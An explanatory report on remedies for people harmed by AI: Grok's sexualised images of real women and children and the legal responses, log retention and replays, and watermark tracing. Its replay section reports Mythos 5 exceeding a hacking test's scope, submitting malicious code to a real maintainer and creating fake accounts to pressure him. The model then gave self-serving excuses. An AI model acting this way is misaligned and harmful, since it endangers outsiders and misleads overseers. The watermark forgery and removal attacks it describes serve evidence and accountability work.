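In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes or posing them sexually, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) puts the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million at least. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

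The Center randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made in that period and classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, with AI assistance, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample is large enough to give a fairly precise overall proportion, but any mistakes by the AI classifier would carry over into the total. The estimate counts images, so it does not show how many people Grok's users harmed.

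#### What the company changed

X restricted the feature on 14 January, although the separate Grok app reportedly continued to produce undressed images of people. According to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images*, xAI said in court that it had added filters, further limited sexualised images of real people, and allowed only paying subscribers to generate images through Grok's account on X.

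The changes do not seem to have been enough. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites findings reported by Reuters that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described a report that such images were still on the platform. There is some evidence of improvement. In July, a free version of Grok returned an error when NPR, an American broadcaster, asked it to put a woman in a bikini.

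#### What courts and regulators did

Several countries, including Indonesia and Malaysia, opened investigations and imposed temporary bans, Michigan Public reports. The Dutch non-profit Offlimits sued the companies in Amsterdam. On 26 March 2026 the court banned them from generating and distributing images that undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The companies had to confirm in writing to Offlimits how they had complied, or pay €100,000 a day up to €10 million. The judge accepted that X had made some changes but found it unclear whether they worked. According to The Record, the penalty was there to hold the companies to the efforts they said they were making.

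Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, was slower. It opened its investigation on 12 January, and the case was still open after the October update, with no finding against X, as *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But the investigation covers X, the group's deployer, and not xAI, its developer, because the Online Safety Act gives Ofcom limited power over the creation of illegal images by stand-alone chatbots, as MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports.

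The European Commission's investigation of X was also unresolved in early December. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok as a possible risk. Under the amended AI Act, the EU's AI Office alone will supervise most AI systems developed by the same corporate group as their model, which should avoid the division that limited Ofcom.

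The EU also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. The ban covers a provider if the system's design makes such material reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken adequate technical measures against it. A provider is not exempt just because a user requested the material. The ban covers deployers only if they use a system for that specific purpose. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of annual turnover (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

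#### Whether the companies can blame the users

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued Elon Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation under state consumer protection laws. X's safety team replied that users had deliberately got around the safeguards, Popular AI (2026) reports in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*. xAI had already sued a man who used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026) in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. How far blaming users works as a legal defence is a separate question.

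Under the Guiding Principles, the reply seems weak for the images made around January. BSR accepts that a developer is merely linked to a harm when bad actors get past strong protections. But Vergnolle describes users getting these images with a picture and a few words, so they don't seem to have got past strong protections. She also cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Grok resembles BSR's other example, the image app whose maker did nothing about a foreseeable use.

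xAI and X therefore probably contributed to the harm. Somebody might go further and say that they caused it, because Grok posted many of the images itself, but it did so only when users asked. The distinction makes no difference to the duty to remedy.

#### Whether the people depicted received a remedy

By early December 2026, as far as is publicly known, neither company had compensated anyone depicted. Those people had mainly received protection against new images, through the company's own restrictions and the Dutch order. This is a guarantee of non-repetition, though an unreliable one given the later reports.

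Some people have asked for more. Jess Asato, a British MP, is suing xAI in the High Court for three of the five forms of remedy: damages, a formal acknowledgement that the company acted unlawfully, and "effective and permanent technical measures" against further images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

Even getting images removed can be hard. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) describes a complaint by Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founder of MuslimGirl.com. She alleges, in a claim that is unproven, that when she reported sexualised images of herself, X at first hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else.

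Suing can also expose people further. A group of women who brought a proposed class action in California had to fight xAI's attempt to reveal their names. The judge found their fear of retaliation reasonable and let them use pseudonyms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

The two American states may win money, but it would not necessarily reach the people in the pictures. Virginia is seeking restitution for consumers, and many of the people depicted may never have used Grok.

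### The tenant case with downloaded weights

Suppose the software firm in the tenant case had downloaded the lab's weights and run the model on its own servers. The tenant would still lose the invented $12,000, and the charity and the firm would still have contributed to the loss for the same reasons. The firm's position would be slightly worse, because nobody else could correct its copy of the model.

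The lab's responsibility depends largely on when it received the reports of wrong legal deadlines. If they came before it published the weights, it could easily have put a warning next to the download. By saying nothing, it probably contributed to the loss, just as it did when it sold access. Its inability to patch the model later does not change this, because a warning required no control over the firm's copy.

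If the reports came after release, the lab could not repair the software firm's copy and may not have known that the firm had one. It could still have posted a warning and a corrected version on the download page. If it did so promptly, it is probably only linked to the loss, even if the firm never looked at the page again. If it stayed silent, it probably contributed, but the tenant would have a harder time showing that a warning would have helped, because a notice on a download page may go unread. A lab that sells access can write to its customers directly.

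If there were no reports, a careful lab is again only linked to the loss. It should still press the software firm to provide a remedy, but it has very little leverage if it has given the weights away, because it can't threaten to end the contract as a lab that sells access could. It can perhaps enforce the terms of its licence, but the firm can keep using the model in the meantime. Other firms may be running copies with the same fault, and the lab has no complete list of them to warn.

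## Proving what happened with logs and replays

Unlike the tenant in the invented case, a real tenant would have to prove what the caseworker typed, what the assistant answered and why the answer was wrong, without having seen any of it happen. A log, or stored record of the exchange, can establish the first two. Explaining why the answer was wrong may require running the model again.

### What a log needs to contain

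The question and the answer alone are rarely enough to establish what happened, because the product around the model usually adds standing instructions from the firm that built it, and often documents it has looked up, before the model receives the question. If the housing assistant had looked up an old page of court rules, even an excellent model might have repeated the wrong date.

If the software firm's product calls the lab's model over the internet, these organisations would probably hold the records:

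| Item | What it could show in the tenant case | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Whether the caseworker described the case correctly | Software firm, and the lab for a time |
| Output | Whether the assistant gave the wrong date or the caseworker misread it | Software firm, and the lab for a time |
| System instructions | Whether the firm told the model to give dates without any caution | Software firm, and the lab for a time |
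| Model version | Which model to test, and which faults people had already reported in it | Software firm and lab |
| Settings | How much randomness the firm allowed in the answers | Software firm, and perhaps the lab |
| Retrieved documents | Whether the assistant read outdated rules | Software firm |
| Tool actions, such as web searches | Whether the assistant checked the court's website | Software firm and any outside service it used |
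| Time | Which court rules applied, and what the lab knew by then | All of them |

The software firm is in the best position to keep a full set of logs, because everything passes through its product. The lab gets only what the firm sends, and if the firm had downloaded the weights, the lab would have nothing. Outside services that a product calls keep data under their own policies, as OpenAI warns its customers.

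A lab may update a model without changing its public name, so the log should record the exact version. OpenAI includes a date in some version names, as in gpt-5.5-2026-04-23.

An investigator would also want the training data, since the assistant picked up the firm's outdated rules in training, before anyone asked it a question. No computer log covers what the caseworker then told the tenant, so the tenant depends on the charity's case notes for that.

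### How long the labs keep conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their retention periods. The OpenAI periods in the table come from the rules for its API, which other companies use to build on its models, and from *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The Anthropic periods come from the mid-2026 versions of *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *How long do you store my data?*, and from *Covered Models*, which lists Anthropic's most capable models.

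| Service | Normal period | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in logs that OpenAI keeps to detect abuse | Longer if the law requires it or to protect others from harm; no logged text for customers with zero retention |
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days for temporary chats |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Up to two years for flagged breaches of the usage policy; no routine storage under a zero-retention agreement |
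| Claude, personal accounts | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to five years, without identifying details, if the user allows training |
| Anthropic's most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 | At least 30 days, then automatic deletion | Zero retention for some business customers, for a limited time |

Organisations that buy ChatGPT for their staff can set their own retention period, with a minimum of 90 days according to ChatGPT's listing in Slack's app marketplace. So if the charity's caseworker had used the charity's ChatGPT workspace, the record might well have lasted longer than it would with a specialised product built on the API.

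API customers also have some control over how long records are kept. One OpenAI interface stores no text conversations beyond the abuse logs, another stores responses for at least 30 days by default, and a third keeps conversations until the customer deletes them. OpenAI also keeps uploaded files and fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them. If the software firm had trained its assistant through OpenAI, the outdated rules could still be stored there long after the conversation was gone.

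Under a zero-retention contract, the lab doesn't store the text of prompts and answers, though OpenAI makes exceptions for some features and for images that may show child sexual abuse. OpenAI has to approve each customer for such a contract. A housing charity could have good reasons to want one, since tenants tell caseworkers about their debts, illnesses and family disputes. But the lab would then have nothing to check if an answer turned out to be wrong.

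Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default refused to offer zero data retention for its most capable models, because some misuse only becomes visible across many requests. It is now introducing an option for customers to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. If such storage becomes common, a harmed person may have to ask the lab's customer, rather than the lab, for the record.

The labs designed these retention periods mainly to catch people who misuse their models, so they work poorly for people harmed by a model's mistake. Anthropic can keep a conversation for two years if its automated checks flag a breach of its usage policy, but asking about a court deadline doesn't breach that policy. The exception for feedback is more useful, because Anthropic keeps the associated data for five years when a user presses the thumbs-down button or sends a bug report. A caseworker who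 noticed the mistake quickly might preserve the evidence this way, if the button in the software firm's product sends the report to Anthropic.

Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the EU's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs for high-risk AI systems. These duties have been postponed and will start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. They will probably never cover the housing-advice assistant.

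### A complaint after 90 days

Suppose the tenant complains 90 days after the caseworker asked about the deadline. The tenant may need that long to hear from the court, work out what went wrong and find help. If the lab deletes conversations after 30 days, it will have deleted its copy 60 days before the complaint.

The lab can then truthfully say it doesn't know what its model answered. The charity can blame the assistant, and the software firm can suggest that the caseworker described the case badly. Unless one of them kept a copy of the exchange, nobody can disprove either claim. This is worst for the tenant, who has to persuade at least one of them to pay. If the caseworker pasted the answer into an email, a watermark might help trace the text to the lab's model, but it would not reveal the question. In court, EU product liability law may help the tenant through disclosure orders and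 presumptions.

Evidence of what the lab knew may last longer than the record of its model's answers. The lab could keep the earlier reports of wrong deadlines for years as feedback, while the answer that cost the tenant $12,000 is gone within a month.

Old records can reveal incidents months later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. By July 2026, a scan of roughly 141,000 stored transcripts had found three. In August, Anthropic checked transcripts the scan had missed and found the fourth, which dated from January. If the company had deleted its test records after 30 days, the evidence of that incident would have been gone by early March. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

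Those were mostly records of Anthropic's own tests and training, though, and keeping them is much less intrusive than keeping what the public types.

### The New York Times case and the privacy of other users

One party's need for evidence can conflict with other people's privacy, as it did in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to erase, according to *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI* (Gross, 2026).

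According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most use of the API, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI argued that the newspaper's demand was far too broad, broke the company's privacy promises to its users, and rested on speculation that something in the chats might help the newspaper's case.

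OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October the company was still holding some conversations from April to September, because the newspaper continued to demand them. It kept them in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

Gross reports that in January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed a separate order in the dispute, compelling OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations.

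OpenAI had a reasonable complaint about the preservation order, because it affected a huge number of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit and overrode a deletion button they relied on. But the newspaper also had reason to worry, because no court can bring back a chat once it is gone. Such an order also can't preserve text that a company never stored, so customers with zero-retention contracts were spared while people with free accounts had their deleted chats preserved. This limit gives any company that fears a lawsuit a reason to arrange zero retention.

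The tenant needs the record of only one conversation, whereas a publisher like the newspaper may need a very large sample to show how often a model reproduces its articles. A company could suspend deletion of that one record as soon as it receives a complaint, which would affect hardly anyone else. OpenAI's rules seem to allow this, since they permit longer storage where it is reasonably necessary to protect a third party from harm.

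But a freeze only works if the record still exists, and the lab's copy is gone by day 90. Somebody in the chain has to keep records for longer than 30 days by default. The charity seems the best choice because it already holds a confidential file on the tenant, and adding the question and answer would reveal little that it doesn't know. The software firm could keep the model version, settings, retrieved rules and times for several years without keeping anything about the tenant. Together these records would be enough to reconstruct the exchange without the lab storing everyone's conversations.

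But this leaves the evidence with two organisations that may owe the tenant money, so it would be safer if the charity also gave the tenant a copy of the advice.

### How a replay works

Even a complete log shows only that the assistant gave the wrong date, not why. The software firm could say that the lab's model was bad at dates, and the lab could say that the firm had trained the model on old rules.

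A replay can test such claims. The investigator runs the preserved model with the same prompt, instructions, documents and settings, then changes one of them and runs it again. Because a model's output is usually partly random, a single run proves little, so the investigator has to run each version many times and compare how often the error appears.

A replay works only if the model still exists. If the lab has withdrawn that version, or the software firm has overwritten its fine-tuned copy, the conversation can't be replayed even from a perfect log. When the companies receive a complaint, they should therefore preserve the model as well as the conversation.

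### The UK institute's replay of its own incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has used replays to investigate an incident in its own tests. It had given Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

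According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

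Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. One possible explanation for the attack was that it didn't know the maintainer was a real person. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation.

#### Design

During long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real human with no connection to the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. They tested nine versions, with 0 to 16 added statements in steps of two, and ran each 25 times, for a total of 225 runs per model. Another program simulated the internet, so no run could hurt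 anyone.

In separate runs, the researchers asked the model directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

#### Result

Once the summary included about four of the added factual statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it carried on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements included. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it carried on in only three of 25 runs.

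The model's mistaken belief about the maintainer therefore does not seem to explain the attack, or at least correcting the belief would not have been enough to prevent it. An explicit prohibition made much more difference. If the maintainer had suffered a loss and sought a remedy, the institute could have pointed out that Anthropic's model ignored plain evidence of harm, and Anthropic could have pointed out that a clear instruction usually stopped the model.

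The study gives good reason not to rely on a model's own explanation of why it did something, even though asking for one would be much easier. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but plenty of human programmers have such a file. All the flawed arguments that the researchers catalogued supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have excused the attack.

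The researchers also built 100 new scenarios to find out whether the incident was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and five of the seven other models tried at least once. These scenarios were not replays, so they provide little evidence of what caused the original attack. But they matter for foreseeability, because a company that has seen the results can hardly claim that a similar incident could not have been expected.

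#### Limits

The replays only approximated the incident. Because the researchers removed the misleading words from every version, including the one with no added statements, they could not measure how much those words had contributed to the original attack. They also put the prohibition in the summary, whereas developers would normally put it in the system instructions or the user's request. They counted a run as an attack even if the model only prepared one, and they relied on another AI model to classify the runs.

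A model may also behave differently if it detects that its surroundings are fake. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results for this reason. The problem should be smaller for a question about a court deadline, which looks the same in a replay as it did the first time.

The study covers only hacking exercises. The institute investigated its own incident, with close cooperation from the company that made the model, and both organisations had an interest in the outcome. The institute is sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate review.

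### Replaying the tenant's question

A replay in the tenant case would be simpler, because the assistant only answered a question. In this invented example, an independent expert asks the assistant the caseworker's exact question 200 times, and it gives the wrong deadline 180 times. The software firm then trains a second copy of the lab's model on the same material with the court rules corrected. This copy gives the wrong deadline in 12 of 200 runs.

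The error rate falls from 90% to 6%. The share of the wrong answers that disappears along with the outdated rules is the excess fraction:

(0.90 − 0.06) / 0.90 ≈ 0.93

Of every 90 wrong answers from the original assistant, about six would probably have occurred even with correct rules. The outdated rules account for the other 84, or about 93%. With only 200 runs of each version, the true share could plausibly be between about 88% and 96%. That is still strong evidence that the software firm's training data produced the wrong date.

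The lost log matters here as well, because the replay's result depends on having the caseworker's exact question. Without the log, the expert would have to try several plausible wordings. If the assistant got the date wrong about 90% of the time with every wording, the exact one would hardly matter. If the error rate varied from 10% to 90% depending on the wording, the replay would prove very little.

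The excess fraction of 93% applies only to the wrong answer, not to the whole loss. The tenant lost the money because the caseworker also passed the answer on and no lawyer checked it. Suppose, again hypothetically, that a lawyer would have caught 95 out of 100 wrong dates. By the same reasoning, the missing check accounts for 95% of the losses that follow from wrong dates. The two figures add up to 188%, so they can't be shares of the bill, and it would be a mistake to use the first one to charge the software firm 93% of $12,000, or $11,160.

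The lab would probably welcome the 93% result, because it supports the lab's best defence, that the outdated rules were enough to explain the wrong date. But both versions of the assistant in the replay came from a firm that the lab had never warned, and no number of runs can show what the firm would have done with a warning. The firm might have ignored the warning, or it might have tested its assistant on a few court deadlines. With an error rate of 90%, it would have found the problem almost immediately.

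## Tracing content to a model with watermarks and provenance records

A replay only works if the investigator knows which model to run. Unlike the women whose pictures Grok altered in public, many people harmed by AI don't know which company's model was involved, so they don't know where to complain. Someone may find a fake nude image of themselves online, lose their savings to a scam message, or read an article that falsely accuses them of fraud. They have the content itself, but no log or account with an AI company to identify the model.

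Content may carry evidence of which model made it. A watermark is a hidden signal in the words, pixels or sound that a detector can find. A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, about how someone made the file and with what tools. The tenant in the invented case needs neither, because the charity knows whose assistant it used and the software firm knows whose model it trained.

### How a text watermark works

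A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Often several next words would do equally well, and a random number settles which one the model uses. A watermark exploits that freedom. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) describes a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, which works roughly like this:

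1. The lab chooses a secret key.
2. Before each word, the software uses the key and the preceding words to mark a share γ (gamma) of the vocabulary as "green". The green words change at every step, so a reader can't spot them.
3. The software raises the scores of the green words, so the model picks them more often.
4. A detector with the same key works out the green words again at every step and counts how many of them, G, appear among the T words of the text.

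An unmarked text should contain about γT green words by chance. The detector calculates how far the actual count is above that, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose a text has 200 words and a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step. Chance alone would give about 50 green words, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. The counts in the table are invented.

| Text | Words (T) | Green words (G) | Expected by chance | z |
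|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original article | 200 | 90 | 50 | 6.5 |
| Same article after rewording | 200 | 62 | 50 | 2.0 |
| Short message | 40 | 18 | 10 | 2.9 |

The lab has to decide how high z must be before it calls a text marked. With a threshold of 4, the detector flags the original article but misses the reworded one. *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models* (2025) explains that z approximately follows a standard normal distribution when an unmarked text is long enough. This means z exceeds 4 in only about 32 of every million such texts. A threshold low enough to catch the reworded article would wrongly flag about one unmarked text in 40.

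The figure of 32 in a million is somewhat low, because an exact calculation for a 200-word text gives about 60 in a million. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also warns that this test produces more false alarms in practice than the theory predicts. Both calculated rates are very small when testing one suspicious article, but a platform that screened 100 million unmarked posts would wrongly flag several thousand.

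Short texts are a bigger problem for people who have been harmed. The short message in the table has the same proportion of green words as the original article, 45%, but at 40 words it is too short to reach the threshold. Many scam messages are about that length. Factual text is also hard to mark because the model has fewer words to choose from. If the caseworker in the tenant case had pasted the assistant's answer into an email, the court deadline would carry almost no signal.

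Anthropic now watermarks Claude's text using a slightly different method. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the key and the last few words replace the usual random number, so Claude doesn't favour any particular set of words overall. The detector checks whether the sequence of choices fits the key. *Claude now watermarks its text*, an article on the research group blog Blopig, notes that Anthropic hasn't published its exact settings. This makes it hard for outsiders to work out how much text the detector needs.

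### SynthID and its public detector

Anthropic's method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. SynthID is Google's family of watermarks for text, images, video and audio. Before publishing SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind tested it on a portion of the answers Gemini gave users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for unmarked answers. Anthropic reports that the difference was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't make answers noticeably worse, but user ratings don't measure how well it survives editing.

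The image, video and audio watermarks have spread quickly. Google had marked over 10 billion pieces of content by May 2025, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*. By October 2026 the total was more than 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

In October 2026, Google opened its detector website to everyone. It covers images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. It doesn't accept text, although the 2025 version for selected testers did. InfoQ (2026) listed ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, among the companies adopting Google's SynthID watermark in May, but the detector's front page doesn't list it. Someone who received a scam call in a cloned voice might therefore get no match even if the recording carries a watermark.

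A positive result from Google's SynthID Detector means that a model using SynthID probably made or edited the file, according to the detector's FAQ as summarised in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). Several companies use SynthID, but two older tools can narrow the list, because Gemini recognises only Google's marks and OpenAI's website recognises only OpenAI's (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). If neither finds a match, Nvidia and Kakao are the most likely remaining candidates.

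### Signed provenance records

Many companies also attach provenance records, known as Content Credentials, to files. The records follow an open standard called C2PA, named after the coalition that maintains it. When a model makes an image, the company's software writes a short statement, for example that Claude produced or processed the file, and signs it with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public certificate. The signature also covers a digital fingerprint of the file, so a valid record copied onto another picture would fail the check.

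Camera makers use the same standard. Google's Pixel 10 phone adds such records to photographs, according to daily.dev. If someone turns a person's holiday photo into a sexual image, the signed original could help show which version is fake.

Checking a C2PA record requires no secret, which is an important advantage over a text watermark. Anthropic offers a free checker for Claude's files, and other software that supports the standard can also read the records.

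However, the record is stored alongside the picture, not in its pixels, so it's easy to lose. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, converting a file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove the record. Social media platforms commonly resize and compress uploaded pictures, which can have the same effect. A fake image may therefore have lost its record by the time it reaches the person it depicts. A watermark in the pixels is more likely to survive, which is a good reason to use both a watermark and a record.

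### Removing and forging marks

In an October 2025 paper, DeepMind researchers tested a version of the image watermark meant for partner companies. Rijo reports that the detector found 99.72% of the marks even after the most damaging alterations they tried, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. It wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked images, about 30 times the rate in the text example. The results are impressive, but they come from the company that makes the watermark.

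Deliberate attacks can do much more damage. UnMarker, a removal tool that two University of Waterloo researchers presented in 2025, reduced the best detection rate to 43% for image watermarks that alter a picture's structure, without access to the detectors. People have also published tools they say remove SynthID, according to the European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight. Google maintains that none of these methods works, according to *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia*.

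Watermarks are easier to remove from text. The United Nations University (UNU) points out that rewording can remove most of a text watermark without changing the meaning. This takes no special skill, since another AI model that doesn't add watermarks can do the rewriting.

Forgery is more worrying for deciding who owes remedy, because it could lead to a complaint against the wrong company. An attacker can collect many answers from a marked model, learn which word choices the key tends to produce, and write new text that follows the pattern. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich reported that they could forge or remove several text watermarks this way for less than $50, with an average success rate of over 80%. *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, a later work by members of the same group at ETH's SRI Lab, examines whether such attacks work on Google's version. Some image watermarks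 can also be forged. A 2025 study of one type found that a single marked picture could be enough to forge the mark on others.

So far, an ordinary scammer has little reason to forge a lab's watermark when an unmarked model is available, but someone who wants to embarrass the lab does. A lab that faces an expensive claim can also raise forgery as a defence. If the lab still has its logs, it could search them for the disputed text, and a match would be much stronger evidence of the text's origin than the watermark.

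### What a match proves

Suppose a detector finds Claude's watermark in an article that falsely accuses someone of fraud. Unless somebody forged the mark, Claude probably processed the text at some point. According to Anthropic, the watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. It also appears in translations, because Claude chooses every word of them. If somebody wrote the accusation in Polish and had Claude translate it, the English version would carry the watermark even though a human invented the lie. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) makes a similar point about press officers who use Claude to tidy up their own drafts.

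A match also does not identify who gave Claude the instructions. Anthropic states that nothing in the watermark or its key would let anyone identify the user, the organisation or the conversation. Only Anthropic's logs might identify the account, if it still has them. A watermark cannot show who published the article either, and in a defamation case the publisher may have done most of the damage.

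Claude's watermark also doesn't identify the companies between the developer and the user. It comes from the model, so it appears whether people use Anthropic's own app, a cloud service such as AWS, or another firm's product built on Claude. A match therefore leads the harmed person to the developer, even though a fine-tuner or deployer may have contributed much more to the harm.

Someone who lost money to a scam must also show that the message caused the loss. A watermark match can't show this, because the message would carry the same watermark even if the person had deleted it unread.

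Under the Guiding Principles, a match between the content and a lab's model is good evidence that the lab is at least linked to the harm, but not that it contributed to it. Once the lab confirms the match, though, it knows about that kind of misuse, just as it would after a complaint.

Failing to find a watermark proves very little, because the text may be too short, someone may have reworded it, or it may come from a model that adds no watermark. Anthropic also warns that six of its older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, may not mark text reliably if someone changes certain settings that control the output's randomness. Companies that build products on a model often adjust such settings for ordinary reasons.

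### Who can run the test

The harmed person may be unable to test a text for a watermark. A detector needs the lab's secret key, which the lab can't safely publish because anyone who had it could forge the watermark or check that they had removed it. Unlimited access to a detector would also be risky, since an attacker could keep changing a few words and retesting until the detector no longer found the watermark. SynthID's website has daily limits and bans automated bulk checks, which should make such attacks harder.

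Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people can't test for Claude's watermark. As of early December 2026, Anthropic offers its text detector only to approved organisations. These include regulators, police forces, news organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups in the EU, as well as some businesses that have to check their own output. Anthropic plans to widen access, but the eligible groups don't currently include people who think Claude has harmed them.

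| What the person has | What might identify the model | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Image, video or audio file | SynthID watermark | Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account |
| File with its original data intact | C2PA record | Anyone with suitable software |
| Text from a recent Claude model | Claude's text watermark | Anthropic and organisations it has approved |
| Content from a model that adds no mark | Nothing in the content itself | Nobody |

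Someone defamed by a text therefore has to persuade an approved organisation to run the test, or ask the lab. The lab has a conflict of interest, because a match could expose it to a claim. A regulator or civil society group would be a better choice, and could report the score and threshold as well as the verdict, so that both sides could see how close the result was.

A person who doesn't know which lab's model produced the text may also need to run several tests, because no single detector covers all the major labs. Each lab has its own key and possibly its own method, so Anthropic's detector can't recognise another company's text.

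### Why open-weight models are a gap

A lab that runs a model on its own servers controls the software that chooses each word, so users can't turn off the watermark. Whoever downloads an open-weight model controls that software themselves. The original release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, added its watermark in a separate step of the published code, and anyone could delete that step.

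Researchers have tried to train watermarks into the weights, but further training can weaken them. If watermarking software is instead included with the model download, the secret key may be included too, which would let someone forge the watermark.

Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* points out that many open-source and independently trained models add no watermark, so detection will never be complete. Careful criminals are likely to choose such models. Watermarks are most useful against people who don't know about them or don't bother to remove them. They may catch many people who make cruel images of classmates or colleagues, but probably fewer professional scammers.

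The gap also discourages labs from marking their output. Marking makes a lab easier for harmed people to find, and a lab that publishes an unmarked model may escape complaints because nobody can trace anything to it. Voluntary marking would therefore penalise the more responsible lab, which is one of the better arguments for making it compulsory.

### The marking laws in Europe and California

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of new AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that machines can read and detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

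Article 50 has exceptions, including one for tools that only help with standard editing, and the law gives providers a transition period for systems they launched before August. Open-source systems are not exempt, but the law can't prevent someone who has downloaded a model from removing its watermark.

The European Commission published the final code of practice on marking in June 2026. It is voluntary, but the law firm Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance with Article 50 (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). About 190 organisations have signed the code, but only 82 signed the section on marking, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Those 82 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

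UNU reports that the code excludes texts of fewer than 200 tokens from marking. This is sensible because the watermark would rarely work on them, but it leaves out most scam texts and many abusive posts. A breach of Article 50 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but none of that money has to go to the person shown in a fake image.

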